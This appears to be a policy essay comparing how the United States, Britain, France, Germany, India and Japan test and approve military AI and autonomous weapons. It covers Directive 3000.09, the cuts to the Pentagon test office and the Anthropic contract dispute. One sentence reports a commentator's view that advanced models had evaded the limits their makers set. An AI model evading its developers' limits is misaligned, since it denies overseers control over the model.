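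The law could express an old American belief that nobody should judge his own case, or a legislature's wish to protect its control of the budget. The timing somewhat favours the second explanation. A House subcommittee investigated the M16 in 1967, but Congress did not create the office until 1983. Americans had good reason to distrust officials throughout that period, which included most of the Vietnam War and Watergate. By 1983, however, military spending was rising steeply, and a bipartisan group of members had taken up weapons testing as a cause. The Pentagon opposed the new office and did not fill the director's post until 1985, which suggests that its leaders did not share any national belief in independent testing.

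One way to choose between the two explanations is to see whether officials keep oversight that no statute requires, since only those who believe in independent testing have a reason to keep it.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The current public version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. When the department announced the revision, an official called it "a clarification, not a major change".

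A programme must first establish whether its weapon chooses its own targets. A missile that an operator fires at a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the formation, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target under the directive.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The services may use supervised weapons without one to defend bases, crewed platforms and, since 2023, uncrewed vehicles, provided that the weapons select only objects as targets and an operator can stop them. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them, are also exempt. A weapon designed to select people as targets for lethal force is never exempt.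 The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon system, which probably includes a language model that ranks targets for an officer.

The service or agency that owns a weapon first decides whether it needs a review, since it has to submit the request. A working group of officials from the policy, legal, engineering and test offices can advise, but only if asked. A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice, and three officials must approve it each time.

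| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
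| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring of changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

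The operational test office has a seat on the working group, sets standards and evaluates the weapons on its oversight list. But its director is not one of the approving officials, and the office cannot veto a weapon.

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three standards. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator if it can't. It must also be robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for these levels, so a weapon would need 3,000 trials without a failure only if someone required a failure rate of one in 1,000.

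An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If they approved a drone for attacking radars in a desert, using it against trucks in a city would almost certainly require a new review, but retraining its model to find the same radars might not. The directive gives no criteria for "substantially", so officials decide which changes are material. Even without a new review, a weapon changed after initial operational testing must be retested enough to show that its critical safety features work as well as before. The test office decides how much retesting to require.

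In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials in the table. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review must still be tested. A later act of Congress, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws), requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one.

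The review was a demanding rule that reflected the American tradition of caution about autonomous weapons, but it is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applied it. In 2019, more than six years after the rule was introduced, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no service had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the deputy secretary had waived it each time. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the department no more forthcoming four years later.

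### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate", and how much judgment is enough depends on the weapon and its use. A ship's captain exercises judgment when he checks what is flying nearby and then turns on a defensive gun that fires without his approval of each shot. A drone that searches a town for military vehicles for six hours is a harder case, because a school bus may arrive hours after launch. The approving officials would have to decide whether limits on the drone's operating time, search area and targets make up for what the operator could not foresee at launch.

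The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that Pentagon policy never used the words "human in the loop". Yet in NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official maintains that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive explains how to get approval for a weapon that attacks without further operator input. Someone who relied on the official's statement would misjudge American policy, much as an observer who believed the Ming court's Confucian language would have misjudged its strategy.

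The vagueness is useful because officials can apply the same phrase to a gun, a missile and a swarm, and both the Obama and Biden administrations could accept it. But the phrase rules out so little that its continued use is only weak evidence of a shared belief.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to drop every "non-statutory or redundant" function. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), left the office with 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. It also ended the office's contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

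The apparent size of the cut depends on what is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the earlier staff at 94. The GAO counted authorised civilian posts, including empty ones, and found a fall from 126 to 30, according to the U.S. Senate letter. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. By these figures, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. The GAO attributes the reduction in the list to several factors, so the smaller workforce may not fully explain it.

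Officials told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they also lacked access to the central store of test data, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran it. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who had provided continuity between administrations and whose rank had put them on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes. According to POGO, the weapons the office dropped from operational testing included the Army's new XM7 rifle, although the failures of an earlier Army rifle had helped lead to the office's creation.

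The statute protected the office's existence but not its size. This supports the legislative explanation over the cultural one, because officials cut the oversight that the law did not require. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Hegseth himself used the statute to decide what to cut. A secretary who shared the supposed tradition of independent testing could have used another standard, such as which reviews had found dangerous faults. The GAO asks whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees programmes on the fast purchasing route, which suggests that the auditors were not relying on habit to protect it.

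Congress responded with another law, the defence act for fiscal 2026, which required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The GAO found that earlier cuts had already reduced the office's capacity to oversee the programmes still on its list. The Pentagon could argue that a much smaller office needs much less money, but an office that size may be unable to carry out its legal duties.

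### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In context, this seems to mean that the department should accept AI that does not behave quite as intended rather than field it late.

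Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers", and the list that follows includes data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may have meant that tests hold up fielding, or that something holds up the tests. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes the first meaning more likely.

The strategy has the under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in a statute. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary also oversees developers' own tests and gives one of the approvals that autonomous weapons need before formal development. The directive is policy rather than statute, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver does not cover. A lawyer could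 then argue that the board's waiver need not be reported to Congress, because the reporting duty applies to waivers "under" the directive. This is a possible reading of the documents, which do not show that the board has used its power this way.

The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. At 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials would take the whole month, leaving no time for integration or security checks. The memorandum itself sets the same deadline for office software and for tools for planning attacks, although a failure in a program that drafts memos matters much less.

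Hegseth still ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, along with continuous trials by ordinary users in the field. Such trials can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss. But the directive's definition of fielding excludes experiments, so a unit could in principle use an autonomous weapon in repeated experiments without the second senior approval. Future funding will also depend on the metrics, and a widely used system can score well on usage while making mistakes that nobody records.

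### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that. It also requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Its other main aims are faster adoption, use of commercial models, and accountability through the chain of command.

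Observers drew opposite conclusions from the order. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the testing requirement as a sign that the administration had become more careful, partly because advanced models had evaded the limits their makers set. The privacy group EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, thinks the order pays only lip service to civil liberties. The text gives some support to both readings because it directs officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test rigorously, but doesn't say which takes priority when the two conflict.

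The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the text without announcing it. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the revision loosens the tests, tightens them or mostly changes definitions.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to build the organisation that is meant to lead the use of such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would begin operating by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, purchasing authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

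The order for an annual review will also make lasting cultural beliefs harder to detect in the directive. The first version lasted ten years, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Lasting beliefs can persist even if the text changes every year, but each edition will also reflect that year's technology and secretary.

### Speed and independence

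The case for speed is that soldiers can die because a better weapon arrives late, as well as because a weapon was not tested. In a speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and that the rules must take account of what adversaries are about to field. Long trials also lose some of their value when the software changes before they end. CSIS argues that the directive's categories no longer fit the technology, and that the whole chain of software that finds, selects and strikes a target should be treated as a weapon in its own right, which could bring more software under review.

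Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work. This is reasonable for the forces as a whole, but the officers who want a reliable weapon in five years are often not the ones who have to meet a deadline this year.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argued against haste in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, including in countries that host American forces. A government whose citizens died might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. If he is right, fielding a weapon sooner could leave the United States less able to fight, and an adversary could gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people.

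Both sides can pursue speed and testing together. The GAO compared Pentagon rules with the practice of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. It concluded that more testing of this kind could speed up weapons purchases. The two sides disagree about whether the testers have to be independent, since a developer can run fast, frequent tests without outside help. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might get weapons into service sooner but could remove independent oversight. The Pentagon was well placed to show whether that oversight had caused much delay, but according to the U.S. Senate letter, as of May 2026 it had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

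The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published in October 2026. According to NPR, four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to generalize to the rest. The guidelines date from 2021, so the survey cannot show whether the push for speed made compliance worse.

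### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would keep the senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but would specify what a weapon needs to satisfy that phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected its targets. The test office would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, and the Pentagon would record failures and near misses in a central repository. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

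The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so the committee was not trying to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of the text two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted it. In effect, members of both parties wanted more autonomous weapons and a legal duty to test them.

If the draft became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the review, and a revised directive could not abolish it. In June NOTUS reported that the bill had yet to reach the Senate floor. It is unclear whether the final act included these provisions. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, suggests that at least this part had not become law by then, since it allowed for the possibility that Congress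 would not pass legislation for such a command. The draft shows what the committee's members wanted in June, but it does not bind the Pentagon.

The bill gives duties to an office that the same year's budget request would shrink by two-thirds. An office with 30 civilians cannot evaluate everything, even if the law requires it.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

The January strategy also changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses. Anthropic, whose model Claude the armed forces were already using, refused. According to Klare, it insisted in contract talks in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of American citizens. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk",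 which largely shut it out of federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should not have a veto. It also argued that soldiers should not depend on software that its maker can change or withdraw during a war. The June order made this general policy by requiring contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling an AI system, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.

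Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. A developer knows unusually well how its model fails, but it is not an independent tester, because its reputation and sales depend on the findings. It also has no responsibility for the soldiers who might lack a weapon because of its judgment.

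The clause does not exempt anyone from testing. A weapon that used Claude to select and attack targets without further human input would still need the senior review and trials required by the 2023 directive. But the clause removes the supplier's limits on use, so more depends on the government's own checks, and the Pentagon now has far fewer independent testers. The ban on unapproved changes could help the remaining testers, because they could ask for new trials whenever a supplier seeks approval to alter a model.

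Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court's reported reasoning depended on whether Claude was reliable enough to use in a weapon.

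### Optimism, legalism and distrust of bureaucracy

Writers on American strategic culture often describe it as optimistic about technology. This description fits the January strategy well but the 2012 directive less easily, since optimists might be expected to build autonomous weapons first and regulate them later. A defender could say that the directive is also optimistic because it assumes that enough testing can make such weapons safe, but then optimism would explain both strict and loose tests.

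Distrust of bureaucracy has the same problem. In 1983 members of Congress distrusted the officials who bought weapons, so they created an office to check their work, which Hegseth cut back in 2025 because he distrusted the office itself. An analyst who knew about this distrust, but not who would hold power, could not have predicted whether independent testing would grow or shrink.

Legalism is a better predictor. An analyst who thought of Americans as legalistic could have correctly predicted that they would fight over military AI through statutes, contracts and lawsuits, and that even a hostile secretary would leave in place what the law required. But legalism predicts the form of the dispute, not how many trials a weapon gets. A simple rival explanation is that in any country with independent courts and a strong legislature, the losing side has good reason to use them, whatever people there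 believe about law.

An analyst in December 2024 could not have predicted the next eighteen months from these three traits without also knowing the politics of the new administration. Optimism and distrust of bureaucracy would have suggested cuts, while legalism and distrust of self-interested officials would have suggested stronger oversight. According to the U.S. Senate letter, the Pentagon acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting staff across the federal government, took part in the internal review. The test office was therefore one target of a much broader campaign, most of which had nothing to do with beliefs about force. The war with Iran began after the staff cuts and the January strategy, so it cannot explain either, though rivalry with China may have contributed.

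Kier's approach, which looks at organisations rather than nations, fits better than any of the three national traits. Congress, the test office and the officials who run weapons programmes have wanted different things from testing since at least 1983. Knowing what each wants does not settle which of them will prevail, and in these cases elections and statutes did much to decide it.

The strongest evidence for a lasting American belief concerns constraints on weapons rather than testing. The requirement for human judgment appeared in the directive under Obama, lasted through Trump's first term, and was kept in Biden's revision and in a draft that a Republican-led committee approved in 2026. Trump's order also holds commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. Officials and legislators of both parties seem to agree that a person in the chain of command should answer for an attack, but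 they have not agreed on how much testing that person needs to see first.

The cultural explanation can still be tested against events. If independent testing is a real American tradition, a later secretary should rebuild the test office beyond what Congress requires, because officials would return to what they believe in. If the staff come back only when Congress sets their number by law, that would favor the legislative explanation.

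## Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan: different traditions, similar rules

American test rules changed quickly while American culture presumably stayed much the same. The opposite check is to compare states with very different military histories and see whether their rules differ too. Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan are all democracies that debate military AI in public, but they draw very different lessons from the wars of the last century. If tradition shapes testing, their rules should differ on who tests, who may skip a test and what happens after an update.

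### Britain's "must" and "should"

Gray saw Britain as a maritime country, wary of large armies on the continent. Other scholars describe its strategic culture as pragmatic. They say British governments readily send forces abroad, decide case by case and distrust grand doctrine.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, is pragmatic. It has no list of forbidden systems, and whether a system complies depends on how it does its job rather than on what the job is. The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers could change the design until it complies. People must be involved in a "context-appropriate" way that achieves "meaningful human control". Like the American requirement for human judgment, this probably does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

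In the directive, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks good practice. Teams must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that suits the risk. They must test at the edges of the conditions the system was designed for, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They should, but do not have to, give figures for how much of the design conditions their tests covered. The directive gives no acceptable failure rate. Where AI replaces a human or an older machine, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one, which is a sensible standard if the old risk was measured.

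More severe risks need approval from more senior officials. The directive has five ratings, from minor to critical. A service can approve minor risks itself, while critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. But the rating is for residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For example, a drone might be very dangerous without a software limit on where it can fly. A team that assumes the limit works could give the drone a low rating and get approval from a more junior official, even though the tests are partly meant to check whether the limit works.

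Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the directive if they assess and manage the additional risk. This fits the prediction that armies with mission command let officials close to a programme waive its tests. However, the United States also endorses mission command, and only its deputy secretary of defense can waive its senior review.

The directive binds the ministry's staff, but it is not a statute, and an outsider would find it hard to enforce. Its companion volume, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a training tool developed with the ministry's laboratory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) does report publicly on the first year of the senior officers who apply the directive. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements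 and describes practical difficulties in meeting them.

### France draws a line

Accounts of French strategic culture usually start with the defeat of 1940 and with Charles de Gaulle, who concluded that France must be able to defend itself without depending on anyone. They also stress the president's personal authority over the armed forces.

France's best-known rule on military AI divides lethal weapons into two categories. The defence ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, set it out in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). A fully autonomous lethal weapon, or SALA in French, can change its own operating rules beyond the limits first set for it and decide to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. A partly autonomous one, or SALIA, may identify, classify and engage targets, but only in tasks that a commander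 has assigned within a limited area and time.

The government had already renounced SALA, and the committee agreed. It argued that they would break the chain of command, violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces, endanger respect for the law of war and offend the dignity of French soldiers. Much of this reasoning sounds distinctively French, but the resulting rule is less so. A drone that hunts for tanks in a ten-kilometre square for one hour, attacks without human approval and cannot alter its own limits is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review under the American directive. Under the French opinion it is a SALIA, which France may build and use. The French category of forbidden weapons is narrow for much the same reason as China's, because few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders.

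The committee recommends fairly strict testing, with technical and operational validation before a SALIA enters service and throughout its life. A commander may change the drone's mission, but extending the conditions in which it may operate should require a controlled technical process. The chain of command should explicitly approve any new limits, even in urgent situations. The American directive, by contrast, allows a waiver of its senior review in cases of urgent need.

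A later opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers military AI more generally. It calls for AI to be tested in defined uses, rechecked as often as the stakes require, and evaluated in proportion to its risks and benefits. It also puts more weight on speed, arguing that forces facing a mass attack will have to automate some tasks and that commanders should be able to vary the degree of automation. The committee refers to the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, so war probably explains the change of emphasis better than any shift in French tradition.

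These opinions are advisory and neither can stop a programme, even though the law requires France to review the legality of new weapons. The ministry's procedure repeats that review after a weapon enters service if a change could undermine the earlier finding. The armaments directorate, which buys France's weapons, also runs the main technical test centres.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' AI agency, AMIAD, dates from May 2024 and is attached to the minister, according to the ministry's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024). AMIAD's slides for a conference that summer, *Défense et IA* (2024), sum up its mission as putting AI into production. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that in December 2025 the ministry notified the French company Mistral AI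 of a three-year framework agreement, which AMIAD will oversee. AMIAD may test its products carefully, but it is not independent of the result because it exists to speed up adoption.

### Germany's parliament and its strike drones

Thomas Berger's *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998) argues that defeat in 1945 left Germany and Japan with a deep suspicion of military power, which their political institutions then preserved. In Germany this suspicion led to strong parliamentary control. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, and its budget committee votes on every defence contract worth more than €25 million.

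Germany appears to have no public directive comparable to JSP 936. The army's development office published a position paper on AI in 2019, but it set out ideas and ambitions rather than test rules. Successive governments have opposed lethal weapons entirely outside human control. As in France, the test centres for new equipment belong to the procurement office.

Parliament's influence was clearest in the long dispute over arming drones. Germany leased the Israeli Heron TP in 2018 without weapons, and in December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, blocked a plan to arm it. This restraint looked like national character, but it lasted only about a year. In November 2021 a new coalition led by the same party agreed to allow armed drones under conditions, and the budget committee approved funding for the weapons in April 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine between the coalition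 agreement and the funding decision, so the invasion cannot have caused the agreement, though it made the funding much easier to approve.

The companies Helsing and Stark both offer strike drones with software that helps find a target and home in on it. In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that Stark's drone had missed in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that crashes were part of how it develops its products. In February 2026 the budget committee nevertheless approved first orders of roughly €270 million from each company and limited how much the ministry could order later.

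Four misses are limited evidence against the drone. If the attempts were independent, a drone that hits half the time would still miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5 to the power 4). The drone may also have improved over the winter, but no official account explains what changed between October and February, and the public learned of the trials from a newspaper. German members of parliament have more power over a purchase than their French colleagues, who do not vote on individual contracts. The French members could question AMIAD's director at an open hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). A committee that votes on contracts, as the German one does, can ask for a hit rate but is not required to. The Germans used their power to limit spending, and much of the argument concerned the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark.

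### India's five principles

In *Indian Strategic Thought* (1992), a study for RAND, George Tanham argued that India had little tradition of systematic strategic planning and was mostly on the defensive. Many Indian scholars rejected this. Kanti Bajpai, for example, found several competing schools of strategic thought, which is closer to Bloomfield's model of rival subcultures. Anit Mukherjee's *The Absent Dialogue* (2019) is more useful for understanding testing. It describes a system in which civilians control the armed forces but lack expertise, and leave the services much freedom in their own affairs.

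India's framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) fits Mukherjee's account quite well. The chief of defence staff launched it on 17 October 2024 with the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists its five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The principles come with criteria for judging systems, and separate guidelines describe how developers can meet them.

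Nobody outside the ministry can force it to apply any of this. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, finds no explicit, enforceable mechanism and no statutory penalties, so compliance depends on each organisation's internal practice. Gowri works for an Indian defence research institute and supports the armed forces' use of AI, but wants clearer rules. India is also the only one of the five countries that has not joined the treaty containing Article 36, so that treaty does not oblige it to review new weapons.

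DRDO's laboratories develop military AI, and DRDO also has a key role in implementing the framework, according to IndiaAI, a government website. The same organisation may therefore help both to build a system and to define what makes it trustworthy. This kind of conflict of interest led the US Congress to create a separate test office.

### Japan's guideline

Japan's constitution renounces war, and Berger and other scholars regard Japan as one of the most antimilitarist rich countries. A cultural account would predict tight limits on weapons and perhaps a reluctance to build AI into them at all.

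Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) published its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* on 6 June 2025. The guideline divides projects into two tiers. If the AI's output affects a function that can destroy something, the project goes to a legal and policy review before it begins. The project is cancelled if the reviewers find that the weapon could not comply with the law, or that it would be lethal and operate with no human involvement.

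A high-risk project that passes faces technical reviews before it starts, before officials approve the design, before testing and before operation. Ministry staff, who may consult outside experts, check seven requirements, including whether the design discourages operators from relying on the AI too much. For other projects, the office in charge does its own assessment. The Japan Times notes that the ministry is therefore screening its own work, and that the reviews depend on how much data companies agree to disclose.

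The guideline covers only research and development. It recommends that units test prototypes and report the results, then makes them responsible for the risk. It has no rule for retesting a model that engineers retrain two years later. It may also miss some decision-support systems. A program that ranks targets inside a missile system would affect the missile's destructive function, but a separate program that ranks them for a staff officer might count as low-risk. Britain's directive explicitly covers software that develops courses of action.

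In the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the minister said the guideline was meant to manage risk and to give businesses enough predictability to take part. He also linked the use of AI to Japan's rapidly declining population. Japanese antimilitarism may explain why the guideline forbids one kind of weapon, but the need to make up for a shortage of soldiers gives the ministry a strong reason to build others.

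### The rules side by side

| | Who tests or reviews | Risk tiers | Departing from the rules | After an update | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A separate team verifies the model, but may belong to the same programme | Five | Teams may tailor requirements if they manage the risk | Must retest old and new behaviour | No duty; a public report on implementation |
| France | The purchasing directorate's test centres | None fixed; effort in proportion to risk (advice) | Only the chain of command may approve new limits (advice) | Recheck as often as the stakes require (advice) | No duty |
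| Germany | The procurement office's test centres | No public tiers for AI | No public AI rule | No public AI rule | No duty; parliament votes on large contracts |
| India | The services and DRDO | Described as risk-based; no published tiers | No published rule | No published rule | No duty |
| Japan | Ministry reviewers, with outside experts if needed | Two | No named authority; existing projects handled case by case | Nothing specific after development | No duty |

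None of the five has a tester with the legal independence of the American office, and none requires the armed forces to publish test results. Apart from Britain's, their public rules contain little about updates. Countries with very different histories have the same gaps, which weakens the case that tradition explains test rules, although the gaps may only show that the field is young.

The documents' names don't reliably indicate how binding they are. Japan's "guideline" provides for cancelling a project before any money is spent on a prototype. Britain's "directive" sets out many duties, but a team can tailor them.

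### Following a phrase from Washington

Emulation would explain the similarities between some of these documents, because the later ones repeat wording from earlier ones that is unlikely to have arisen independently. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle that its AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. In October 2021 NATO published six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its text on reliability repeats the American principle almost word for word. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 repeats it again, and Japan's guideline reproduces the declaration's measures in full. The later French opinion also calls for systems to be tested for defined uses.

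Engineers who know how trained models fail could have reached the same idea alone, but they would hardly have chosen the same adjectives.

Britain's five principles for military AI come from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which appeared eight months after NATO's own list of principles. The ministry's JSP 936 describes the two sets as closely aligned. British officials also support the NATO board that is writing a certification standard for responsible AI.

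Japan is outside NATO, but it has copied wording and also draws on American testing material. An appendix to its guideline lists 14 tools from a Pentagon toolkit that developers can use to check the technical requirements, and it explains several of the criteria by citing American test manuals. Before the guideline was written, RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, reported that it would also draw on Japan's civilian AI guidelines.

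Imitation explains the other cases less well. The French committee distinguished SALA from SALIA in April 2021, six months before NATO published its principles, and NATO's list contains no such distinction. India is not a formal American ally and had not endorsed the Political Declaration when it launched ETAI. India's five published principles include privacy, which NATO's do not, but none is about human responsibility or control. They look more like a civilian list of AI ethics. According to Gowri, India's defence standards body adopts civilian standards, and India takes part in the international committee that writes them for AI. India may therefore have imitated engineers and regulators rather than allies.

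The American strategy of January 2026 is an early test of whether states that copied the rules will also drop them. Neither Britain nor Japan appears to have withdrawn its rules since. Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review is due by about November 2026. A looser British text in 2027 would suggest that Britain had been imitating the United States, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because ministries are often slow to change their rules for reasons unrelated to whether they believe in them.

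*The Very Long Game* (2024), from the Defence AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, collects 25 country studies, including studies of Iran, Russia and China as well as the five countries here. Overall, they describe armed forces that adopt AI gradually, mostly to improve work they already do, and that struggle with similar shortages of data and skilled people. This is evidence of similarity across a much broader range of traditions. But the editors gave every study the same headings, on how a country thinks about, develops, organises, funds, fields and trains for military AI, and a shared template makes countries look more alike. Testing was not one of the headings. More than half of the countries also belong to NATO, so they are far from 25 independent cases.

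### What remains of tradition

States differ most visibly in the reasons they give and in who makes the final decision. France bases its refusal of SALA on its constitution and on soldiers' honour, and worries about depending on "l'IA des autres", other people's AI. Its choice of Mistral is consistent with that worry, but could also reflect a wish to support a French company. Germany gives a parliamentary committee a vote. Britain has officials judge each case instead of setting a list of banned systems.

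Those differences can affect whether a weapon exists, as the German dispute over armed drones did for years. Their effect on testing is much harder to see. No published rule in any of the five countries sets a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so British, German and Japanese teams could each choose to run 300 trials or 3,000 without breaking a published rule.

### Buying faster than the rules

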